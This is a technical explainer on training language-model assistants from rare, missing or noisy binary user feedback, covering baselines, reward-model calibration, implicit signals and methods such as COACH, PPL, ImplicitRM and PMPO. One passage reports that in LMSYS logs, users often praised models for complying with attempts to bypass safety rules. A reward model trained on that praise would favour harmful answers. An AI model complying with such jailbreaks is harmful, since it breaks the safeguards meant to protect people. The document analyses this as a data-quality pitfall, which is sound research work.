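Mistaken labels do more damage when good responses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are good, and people mislabel a tenth of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. Then 45 good responses and 95 bad ones get a thumbs-up, so about two thirds of the approved responses are bad.

Not every log has this problem. When three-quarters of the labels are positive, as in the ratings from Claude's users, each label can carry up to 0.81 bits. Labels carry the least information on hard tasks with a strict test of success.

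### Approval mixes difficulty with quality

Suppose users like 90% of replies to an easy prompt on average, but like one particular reply only 80% of the time. On a hard prompt, they like 10% of replies on average, but like one particular reply 30% of the time. Subtracting each prompt's average gives the easy-prompt reply a score of −0.1 and the hard-prompt reply a score of +0.2. Training on raw approval would still reinforce the easy-prompt reply more, even though it is below average for its prompt. Collecting more ratings would make the percentages more precise but would not fix this problem.

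Richemond and colleagues explain why leaving out the value function V(x) does more harm with recorded data than with fresh samples. When a model trains on its own new responses, the omission makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction. When the responses come from another system, it also changes the average direction.

A prompt with two equally good replies, A and B, illustrates the difference. Users always like both, and the current model gives each a probability of 0.5, but nine in ten of the recorded replies are A. Every thumbs-up pushes the model towards the reply it belongs to. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the average push on A's logit, the raw score from which the model computes A's probability, is

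0.9 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4

The model becomes more likely to write A only because an earlier system wrote it more often. If the replies were sampled from the current model, both weights would be 0.5 and the updates would cancel. Subtracting V(x) = 1 from each reward also removes the updates, because neither reply did better than expected.

Richemond and colleagues show that a single constant could replace V(x) if every prompt had the same value, which is not the case in a log that mixes easy and hard requests. The learner therefore has to estimate V(x) for each prompt, either from several rated replies to it or from similar prompts. Extra ratings help only if the learner uses them to make this estimate.

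### The standard for "good" moves with the system

In the virtual-dog experiment, people's feedback on the same step depended on how well the dog had behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is useful for teaching because a trainer can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, criticise it once the learner can do better, and stop praising good actions as they become routine.

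The advantage also changes as the learner improves. Suppose three actions in some situation are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, its value there is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and the best action about +2. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, its value is about 3. Those advantages then fall to about −1 and 0, so the best action receives less praise than before.

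An actor-critic method normally trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how much better an action turned out than expected. In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), MacGlashan and colleagues use the trainer's signal f instead and change the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α·f·∇log π(a|s)

where α is the step size and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. If the signals match the advantage on average, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

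The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer sent signals of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. Because people react late, COACH applied each signal to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. TAMER, which treats each signal as a fixed measure of an action's quality, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from parts.

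One of TAMER's failures shows why the interpretation of the signal matters. The trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then rewarded it for driving forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still and received a single reward. That reward was lower than TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, so TAMER lowered the estimate and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

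The robot test was small and qualitative, and the trainer was one of the researchers. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave suboptimally when the signals represent rewards, advantages or the trainer's preferred policy. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges in all three cases.

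Researchers also differ in how they describe the standard a trainer judges by. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, treats feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer wants. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) allows good-or-bad labels for the same action to change during training because the person's expectations of the system may change.

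COACH applies each signal while the policy that prompted it is still running. A company that trains on a log months later may apply signals to a policy that did not prompt them. Suppose users approve a reply when it is better than the assistant's recent average quality, which was 0.3 for the first version and is 0.7 for the second. A reply of quality 0.4 from the first version gets a thumbs-up, and a reply of quality 0.6 from the second gets a thumbs-down. A learner that pools feedback on the two versions will prefer the worse reply. A longer log may mix in more standards. Storing the version with each reply would let the learner estimate a separate baseline for each version, although users' expectations may also change for other reasons.

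### The log may not contain the best behaviour

Suppose the recorded functions for the duplicates request have qualities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and a function of quality 0.9 is possible. Training can give more weight to the better recorded functions, but no weighted average of their qualities can exceed 0.5. More responses from the same system will not help if it never writes the function of quality 0.9.

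The KL-penalised objective has a similar limit. Its best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a tiny probability causes almost the same problem. With binary rewards and β = 0.5, the objective raises a good response's probability by a factor of at most 7.4, so a one-in-a-million response reaches at most 7.4 in a million. With β = 0.1 it could rise to about 2%, but the learner would first need evidence that the response is good, and the log contains no label for it.

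Richemond and colleagues prove that their loss for recorded data has a unique best solution if the behaviour policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. Without this condition, several policies may fit the labels equally well. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. Users approve A and reject B, and C never appears in the recorded data. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives C a probability of 31% if C is good and 6% if it is bad. Each of these policies, with its own estimate of the prompt's value, fits the labels for A and B perfectly, so we can't tell from the recorded data which is right.

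Neural networks can sometimes get around the limit on reweighting because training on one response also affects how they respond to other requests. The assistant might learn from other requests that dictionaries keep their order, and then write a working function that nobody recorded for this one. However, the labels for this request do not show whether that function works. Developers can also change the starting model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes "mid-training", in which developers first train a model on material that resembles the desired behaviour, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce those successes.

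### Bad luck looks like bad judgement

Outcomes often depend on more than the system's choices. A coding agent's faulty fix may pass an unreliable test by chance, and such accidents are harder to spot when one label covers a long sequence of steps. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a choice among three actions that the behaviour policy took equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time, but it otherwise loses so much that its average is −2.5. The third is also a gamble, and it never pays exactly 1. If a learner copies only the attempts that paid 1, a third of its examples are gambles. Its own average is then

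−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

even though a certain payment of 1 was available. This error persists with unlimited data, because the share of lucky gambles among the successes stays the same.

Paster and colleagues tested Decision Transformer, a model that predicts which action usually comes before a desired result. It averaged −0.02 at best on the gambling task, while a method that estimates the value of each action averaged 1.0 because it also counted the gambles that lost. The remedy here is to average all the outcomes of each choice, including the failures.

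Averaging is less reliable when the log mixes several policies without recording which one produced each attempt. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a skilled policy scores highest, at 20, by moving to one situation, while a clumsy policy does better by moving to a different one, where it scores 10. If a learner assumes the best policy produced all the data, the same behaviour appears to give contradictory results. The learner treats the differences as randomness in the environment and misestimates the value of each situation. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

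Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) addresses the mismatch by attaching the behaviour policy π to every recorded segment. It scores each action by

Q^π(s,a) − V*(s)

The first term is the expected total reward if the recorded policy takes action a in situation s and then continues to choose its own actions. The second is the expected total reward under the best policy from the same situation. The difference is the negative of the regret, the amount lost by not following the best policy. An earlier method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), used Q*(s,a) − V*(s) instead, which assumes that the best policy takes over after the action. Suppose the expected reward is 20 under the best policy, and a poor policy takes the best action but then handles the later steps so badly that its expected reward is only 10. CPL scores the action 0 and PPL scores it −10, because only PPL takes the poor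 policy's later steps into account.

Cho and colleagues show that this score equals

α·[log π*(a|s) − D(π‖π*; s,a)]

where π* is the best policy, α is a constant and D adds up how far the recorded policy departs from the best one in the steps that follow, with less weight on distant steps. PPL puts the model being trained in place of π* and fits these scores to comparisons of segments with a logistic loss like DPO's. It therefore needs no separate reward model.

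PPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer, picking an object from a bin and pressing a button. Each task had four datasets. Two contained behaviour of more uniform quality, and two mixed policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. In one dataset of each type, all pairs of segments were compared, and in the other, each segment appeared in only one comparison. PPL had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and it beat CPL in 22. On bin picking with mixed data and few comparisons, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 18% for CPL and 48% for P-IQL, a method that learns a reward model and value functions. P-IQL was best in nine of the other ten combinations, but PPL used only about 6% as many parameters.

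The test conditions favoured PPL. No people were involved, and the comparisons came from an expert model that ranked segments by estimated regret, the quantity PPL assumes people judge by. The labels were also comparisons rather than marks of success or failure.

In the experiment most relevant to an ordinary log, Cho and colleagues treated the policy labels as missing and assumed instead that each segment came from a policy that always takes exactly the recorded actions. Performance fell slightly on the more uniform data and substantially on the mixed data, where the labels were most needed. Cho and colleagues note that recording the policy usually takes little effort when developers generate the data themselves, but a learner cannot reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

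### How far volume compensates

Richemond and colleagues point out that binary labels can be collected on a much larger scale than comparisons, because users can give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas comparisons usually come from paid raters. Comparisons may also become more expensive as models improve, because raters find it harder to choose between two strong responses.

A comparison between two responses carries at most one bit of information. At a success rate of 5%, it takes about 3.5 binary labels to carry one bit, so a company that could collect a hundred labels for the price of one comparison would get far more information for its money. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would need 88 labels, and the advantage would nearly disappear.

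Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed KTO expecting more data to make up for a weaker signal, and it needed less extra data than they had thought. When they split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the desirable examples. This is good evidence that single labels can be enough, but it does not cover the most extreme imbalances. Removing 90% of the desirable examples from a balanced set leaves about one for every ten undesirable ones, and labels in that proportion still carry up to 0.44 bits each.

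Counting bits can also underestimate a label's value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that predicting text supplies far more information, but most of it has little to do with the task, whereas every bit of a pass/fail reward concerns success. *bits per sample* also accepts that these bits are especially valuable, but argues that the model gets them only once it succeeds reasonably often.

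The speculative explanation assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want, and it describes training on fresh attempts. A log of old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provides neither an exact reward nor fresh attempts. A large log can still contain enough successes to learn from, even if they are rare. But if raters approve only very good replies, the log doesn't show which of the rejected replies were better. It also doesn't separate a reply's quality from the difficulty of its prompt, and it can't supply responses that were never recorded. A company with millions of single ratings would probably find a smaller set of prompts, each with several rated replies and a record of which model version wrote them, more useful than another million single ratings.

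## Training a reward model on rare, missing and selective labels

A pointwise reward model scores each response on its own, so developers can train it on a log that holds one response per prompt. In the plainest version, they add a small output layer to a language model and train it as a classifier to predict P(good | x, y), the probability that a person approves the response. For each labelled response, the cross-entropy loss is

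−[ℓ·log p + (1 − ℓ)·log(1 − p)]

where ℓ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and p is the classifier's prediction. If people approve 30% of responses of some kind, the average loss on them is lowest at p = 0.3. The score therefore has a meaning of its own, which a reward fitted to comparisons lacks.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single labelled responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had not. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But about half of these labels were positive and every response had one, whereas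 in real logs positive labels can be rare and many responses can have no label.

### Undoing the effect of oversampling

Han and colleagues wanted to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, 88% of random batches of 128 messages contain no hearts. They therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts.

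A classifier trained on this mixture overstates the real probability of a heart. The correction uses odds, p/(1 − p):

real odds: 0.001/0.999 = 1/999

odds in the training set: 0.1/0.9 = 1/9

The oversampling has multiplied the odds by 999/9 = 111 for every kind of reply, provided that the developers picked the examples at random within each class. Dividing the predicted odds by 111 recovers the real odds.

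| Prediction | Predicted odds | Real odds | Real probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 1/999 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 1/111 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 9/111 | 7.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 99/111 | 47% |

The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so best-of-n sampling picks the same reply with or without it. But it matters when training uses the probability itself as the reward. Replacing a reply predicted at 50% with one predicted at 90% raises the uncorrected reward by 0.4 but the corrected reward by only about 0.07, so the same KL penalty would allow much more drift with the uncorrected scores. Using the log-odds as the reward avoids this problem, because the correction then subtracts the same constant, log 111 (about 4.7), from every reply's reward, which doesn't change the best policy.

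AUROC, a common measure of classifiers, does not measure the distortion because it depends only on the order of the scores. Han and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that their classifier ranks a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. On a fixed set of prompts, replies from their baseline model had an average score of 0.022, about 22 times the rate at which users gave hearts.

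### Silence is not disapproval

The heart classifier treats every reply without a heart as a 0. This is correct for predicting hearts, but a user may like a reply without giving it a heart. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among the 78 who had never used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing that the features existed (35%). Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They recruited partly through AI forums and their own networks, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general, but they show that users can give no feedback for reasons unrelated to the reply.

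Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe such data with one equation:

Y = Y*·T

Y is 1 if the log records an approving action, such as copying the reply. Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act. The log contains only Y, which leaves four groups of replies:

| Group | Satisfied (Y*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copy recorded (Y) | Example |
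|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | The user pastes a working function into a program |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | The user wanted code to paste, but the function fails |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | The user reads a clear explanation and moves on |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | The user reads a confusing explanation and moves on |

Suppose 60% of the coding assistant's functions satisfy users, and half of the satisfied users copy them. Its explanations of error messages satisfy 90% of users, but only 5% of those users copy the text. Users therefore copy 30% of the functions and 4.5% of the explanations. An ordinary classifier trained on the log learns these rates and scores the functions higher, although the explanations satisfy more users.

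A classifier could still rank replies to the same prompt correctly if users' readiness to act depended only on the prompt, but the reply can also affect that readiness. For example, users may copy code blocks more readily than prose, and a model trained with copying as positive feedback would then learn to write code blocks where prose would have helped more.

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is for data in which some positives are known and the rest is a mix of positives and negatives. Its standard form assumes that satisfied users act equally often on every kind of reply. If the log holds equal numbers of functions and explanations, 75% of all replies satisfy users and users copy 17.25%, so satisfied users copy 23% of the time on average. Dividing the copying rates by 0.23 gives an estimated satisfaction of 130% for functions and 20% for explanations. The first figure is impossible, and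 functions still wrongly rank above explanations, because dividing both rates by the same number does not change their order. Methods that correct for selection bias allow the rate of action to vary, but they need confirmed negatives, which a log of copies does not contain.

### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, which estimates satisfaction and the disposition to act at the same time. A frozen language model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, X. Two small neural networks take X as input: one estimates the probability that the user is satisfied, Ŷ*(X), and the other the probability that the user is disposed to act, T̂(X).

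The method then works out how likely each reply is to belong to each of the four groups. A copied reply is certainly positive and active. For an uncopied reply, leaving out a tiny constant that stabilises the calculation, the probabilities are

negative and active: (1 − Ŷ*)·T̂ / (1 − Ŷ*·T̂)

positive and passive: Ŷ*·(1 − T̂) / (1 − Ŷ*·T̂)

negative and passive: (1 − Ŷ*)·(1 − T̂) / (1 − Ŷ*·T̂)

The denominator is the probability that the user does not copy the reply. With the true rates from the example, the probability that the user was satisfied is 43% for an uncopied function and 90% for an uncopied explanation.

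These probabilities replace the missing labels in two cross-entropy losses. Let w be the probability that the reply is in either positive group, and v the probability that it is in either active group. The two networks minimise the averages of

−[w·log Ŷ* + (1 − w)·log(1 − Ŷ*)] and −[v·log T̂ + (1 − v)·log(1 − T̂)]

Training alternates between recalculating the group probabilities and updating the networks with those probabilities held fixed. An uncopied explanation therefore counts as 90% of a positive example and 10% of a negative one, whereas an ordinary classifier would count it as fully negative. After training, developers keep the satisfaction network as the reward model.

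Wang and colleagues prove that the first loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that its expected value equals the loss calculated from everyone's true satisfaction. This condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities come from the two networks and are correct only if the networks already are. Developers cannot check the networks against the log, because they can estimate only the product of the satisfaction and action probabilities from it. A copying rate of 30% is consistent with 60% satisfaction and half of users acting, but equally with 30% satisfaction and everyone acting, and nothing in the training procedure moves the networks away from either solution. The two losses are also symmetric, so swapping satisfaction and action would fit the data just as well. Developers need outside information to separate the two, such as paid reviewers' ratings of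 a random sample of uncopied replies.

On three datasets, ImplicitRM predicted the true labels better than 15 other methods. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Uncopied treated as bad | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
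| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

SelectMix, a method for noisy labels, had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on the first two datasets. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. An AI judge rated 93% of the model's answers to HarmBench's adversarial prompts as safe when ImplicitRM was used to train the reward model, compared with 91% for the best alternative and 84% when uncopied replies were counted as bad.

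However, Wang and colleagues simulated user actions, such as copying, in these experiments. They took datasets with existing ratings, split the ratings into good and bad at the median, and made the chance of acting depend only on the label. They then hid or revealed good labels at random until a chosen share was visible. Every good reply therefore had the same chance of a visible label, as standard PU learning assumes. The simulation left out the difference between functions and explanations that motivates the method.

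The results are good evidence against treating silence as disapproval, which causes larger errors when fewer satisfied users act. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² exceeded the ordinary classifier's by about 0.65 when 10% of good replies had visible labels and by 0.10 when 90% did. The results are weak evidence that ImplicitRM can correct for users who act more on some replies than on others. The method also assumes that users copy a reply only when they are satisfied with it, but a developer may copy a faulty function to show a colleague what went wrong.

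### What users write after a bad reply

Even deliberate clicks are noisy. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on a chatbot that Meta released to the public, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

Many more users react in words, for instance by pointing out an error or asking again. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted over 170,000 such reactions from chat logs, and reports that training on them helped. These reactions have the opposite gap to copies, because complaints are common and praise is rare. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. *DRIFT* (2025) works around the shortage of praise by using responses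 that drew real complaints as bad examples and sampling good ones from the model in training.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical about such data. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages (88%) contained feedback, far more than the 18% Peng et al. found. This is partly because Liu et al. counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, while Peng et al. chose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong.

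Extracting feedback from conversations is also error-prone. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Correctly identified praise can still be a bad training signal. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model ignore its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. A reward model trained on this praise would learn to favour harmful answers. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average, so praise can be a useful signal there.

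Liu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the feedback. KTO, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, had mixed results. On WildBench, a set of long and complex requests, it lowered the score of one model, Vicuna, from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. The other model, Mistral, clearly improved in three of four comparisons and barely changed in the fourth. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised replies, with or without the user's complaint, and trained the models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on the short questions of MT-Bench from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4.

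### Whether the feedback or the judge is at fault

The scores in that study came from AI judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges undervalue feedback. They asked two models to revise 1,000 criticised replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. An AI judge also compared the two revisions of each reply. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

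These figures for real conversations are approximate, because a second AI judge decided whether a revision had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was low (a kappa of 0.24). The result is more convincing for replies where the researchers had inserted errors, such as a reversed condition in a program. The kappa for those replies was 0.81, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

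Liu and colleagues' data partly support the criticism. On LMSYS, their reward model scored the rewrite informed by feedback above a fresh answer in only 19% of cases when given just the original request, but in 48% when also given the feedback. Much of the apparent harm therefore arose because the reward model lacked information about what the user wanted, though even with the feedback included, the rewrites did no better than fresh answers.

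For binary labels, the more important finding is that only 48% of the complaints in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' real data applied to everyone who might ask the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This comment helps the model revise the recipe, but if a pipeline records only a thumbs-down, the reward model learns that an ordinary pasta recipe is a bad answer. Their experiments used the text of the feedback to revise individual replies, so they don't show that training on binary labels works.

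### A reward model from real conversations

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on real feedback. They sorted user reactions in WildChat into levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones, and kept about 186,000 replies across four levels. For each reply, the model predicts the probabilities that the user's reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its loss is the sum of the three binary cross-entropies, and its score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities.

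The 8-billion-parameter version was right in 69.7% of the hard cases in RM-Bench, which test whether a reward model is misled by style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight models trained on comparisons. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, while the best comparison-trained model scored 95.1%. It was also better than those models at separating satisfied from dissatisfied users across different prompts, but that test favoured it because the labels came from the same pipeline as its training data. Peng et al. found that drawing the same number of examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

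Peng et al. used a language model to find and correct the labels on about 572 complaints from users whose requests the chatbot had rightly refused. These labels make up 0.3% of the dataset. Without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter reward model ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 28.5% of cases instead of 90.4%. It did better on harmless requests, ranking the helpful answer higher in 97.0% of cases instead of 72.0%. Liu and colleagues had found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in both of their logs and were not noticeably more common among replies that drew complaints. A developer who checked only the overall error rate could therefore miss a small group of labels that largely determines how a reward model treats refusals.

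### Mouse movements and gaze

Readers of a reply leave some trace even when they don't click or write anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse position and, through a webcam, the approximate gaze of paid online workers as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. In about half of the dataset's 1,336 tasks, workers saw two replies side by side and stated which they preferred.

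Reward models given only the text predicted these choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A simpler classifier that also used reading behaviour reached 64%. People tended to spend more time on the reply they liked and to read further into it. Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. The mouse data was most informative for long replies, which workers had to scroll through. The 64% may be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features on the full dataset before testing. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

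They then used each classifier's predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. An AI judge rated the improvement on a ten-point scale at 0.35 points with mouse data, 0.19 with mouse and gaze data, and 0.12 with text alone. The workers' stated preferences improved the models by only 0.11 points, but these preferences lacked confidence scores, so Chang et al. trained on them with a different loss. The most accurate classifier did not produce the best language models, perhaps because the gaze data was noisy.

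Such signals reduce the problem of missing labels but introduce other distortions, since reading time also depends on a reply's length and its place on the screen. The classifier takes a person's behaviour as input, so it cannot score a new reply until somebody has read it. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

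## Imitating approved responses and suppressing rejected ones

A company can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labelled responses. The simplest way is filtered imitation, which keeps the approved responses, discards the rest and fine-tunes on what remains. Researchers call it rejection fine-tuning when the model in training wrote the responses itself. The loss is the average of

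−ℓ·log π(y|x)

where ℓ is 1 for an approved response and 0 for any other. Without ℓ, this is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which finds the model that makes the recorded responses most likely (maximum likelihood). The label simply gives each response a weight of 0 or 1.

If μ(y|x) is the behaviour policy, the loss is lowest when

π(y|x) = μ(y|x)·P(good|x,y) / P(good|x)

For the duplicates request, this policy writes only working functions, with the same relative frequencies as in the log. If the reference model wrote the log, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective approaches this same policy as β goes to zero. The target is therefore sensible, but a model trained on few approved responses may not get close to it.

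At a success rate of 5%, filtered imitation discards 19 of every 20 responses, and a request whose recorded attempts all failed contributes nothing to training. An easy request with a 90% success rate contributes 18 times as many examples as a hard one with 5%, so the model trains mostly on what it can already do. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) add in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training on successes alone keeps the model close to the policy that produced them, which limits how far it can improve before developers have to generate new responses.

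Imitating good answers also does little to discourage near misses, which are plausible but wrong answers. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that training on correct answers to multiple-choice questions barely lowered the likelihood of near misses. Training on wrong answers made the model better at identifying near misses, and the model learned more from near misses than from other wrong answers.

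The discarded responses can even be worth copying. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on answers with wrong final results did much better on competition mathematics than the standard instruction-tuned version. It scored 5–10% below a model fine-tuned on correct answers. The wrong answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and often contained useful steps such as checking earlier work. Wrong answers from a weak model would probably be less useful for training.

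### Tagging responses as good or bad

Conditional fine-tuning trains on all the labelled responses. Developers add a tag such as "good" or "bad" to each prompt, train the model to reproduce the response, and always use the "good" tag after deployment. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists such prefixes among the established ways of training on failures.

With unlimited data, the model would behave the same under the "good" tag as it would after filtered imitation, because both methods learn the distribution of approved responses. Tagging has an advantage when data is limited, because the same network learns from both approved and rejected responses. For example, the assistant can still learn the programming language and the meaning of the request from the scrambled list.

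The two tags together also contain a judgement of quality. By Bayes' rule,

π(y|x,good) / π(y|x,bad) = odds of approval for y / odds of approval for the prompt as a whole

Suppose people approve 20% of responses to a prompt (odds of 1/4) but approve one particular response half of the time (odds of 1). That response is then four times as likely under the "good" tag as under the "bad" one. Like an advantage, this ratio accounts for the difficulty of the prompt.

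If only one response in a hundred is good, however, the network can fit nearly all the data while ignoring the tag. A lucky attempt also gets the same tag as a skilful one, which led Decision Transformer to copy gambles in the experiment by Paster and colleagues. For this reason, some later methods for long tasks condition on an estimated advantage instead of the raw tag.

### Why pushing down is harder than pulling up

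The opposite of imitating approved responses is lowering the probability of rejected ones, for example by minimising log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives to a rejected response y. This loss has no lower bound. Reducing π(y) from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold reduction, so training never reaches a minimum.

The loss also depends only on the first response, so it does not determine how the other two should share the freed probability. In practice the details of the training procedure decide. If training adjusts the three logits directly, the first small step changes them in the proportions

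−0.5, +0.3, +0.2

The second response gets a bigger boost than the third because it was already more likely. Once many such steps have reduced the first response to 1%, the second has about 82% and the third about 17%. Further training gives the second response nearly all the probability, although nobody preferred it to the third. Ideally, training would remove the first response and keep the ratio between the others, which gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. It can reach this result only if something keeps the model close to its original probabilities.

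Recorded data make the problem worse. Each time training reuses the rejected response, it pushes the response's logit down by an amount proportional to 1 − π, where π is the model's current probability of giving that response. When π has fallen to 1%, this factor is still 0.99. A model that trains on its own fresh samples would produce the response only once in a hundred attempts, so the average factor would be π(1 − π), or about 0.01. Le Roux and colleagues explain that fresh sampling therefore weakens the push as the response becomes rare, while training on a fixed log does not.

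### PMPO: subtracting the failures from everything

In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) derived a loss with such a tie. Their method, PMPO, is a preference-based version of an earlier algorithm, MPO. They tested it on robots and language models.

PMPO aims to maximise the logarithm of the probability that a person approves the model's response. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step (expectation) calculates which responses the reference model would have given if we knew that the person approved:

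q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x,y) / P(good|x)

The second step (maximisation) trains the model to imitate q by maximising the sum of q(y|x)·log π(y|x) over responses. When labels are 0 or 1, the two steps together train the model to imitate only the reference model's approved responses. Developers can then make the improved model the new reference and repeat both steps.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed that P(good|x,y) equals 1 − P(bad|x,y). Putting this into q splits the sum in two:

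Σ q·log π = [Σ π_ref·log π − Σ π_ref·P(bad|x,y)·log π] / P(good|x)

Imitating the approved responses is therefore the same as imitating everything and subtracting the rejected responses. Apart from a constant, the "everything" term is −KL(π_ref‖π), so the tie to the reference model follows from the algebra. In the example with three responses, the bracket becomes

(0.5·log π₁ + 0.3·log π₂ + 0.2·log π₃) − 0.5·log π₁

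The terms for the first response cancel, and the remaining expression is highest when the three responses have probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The model therefore learns the correct probabilities without training on any approved responses.

PMPO averages over the rejected responses alone. The exact weight on the KL term is then 1 divided by the share of responses that people reject, which is 2 in this example. Other weights give different results:

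| Weight on the KL term | Best probabilities for the three responses |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | None, because the score rises without limit as the first response approaches 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 |

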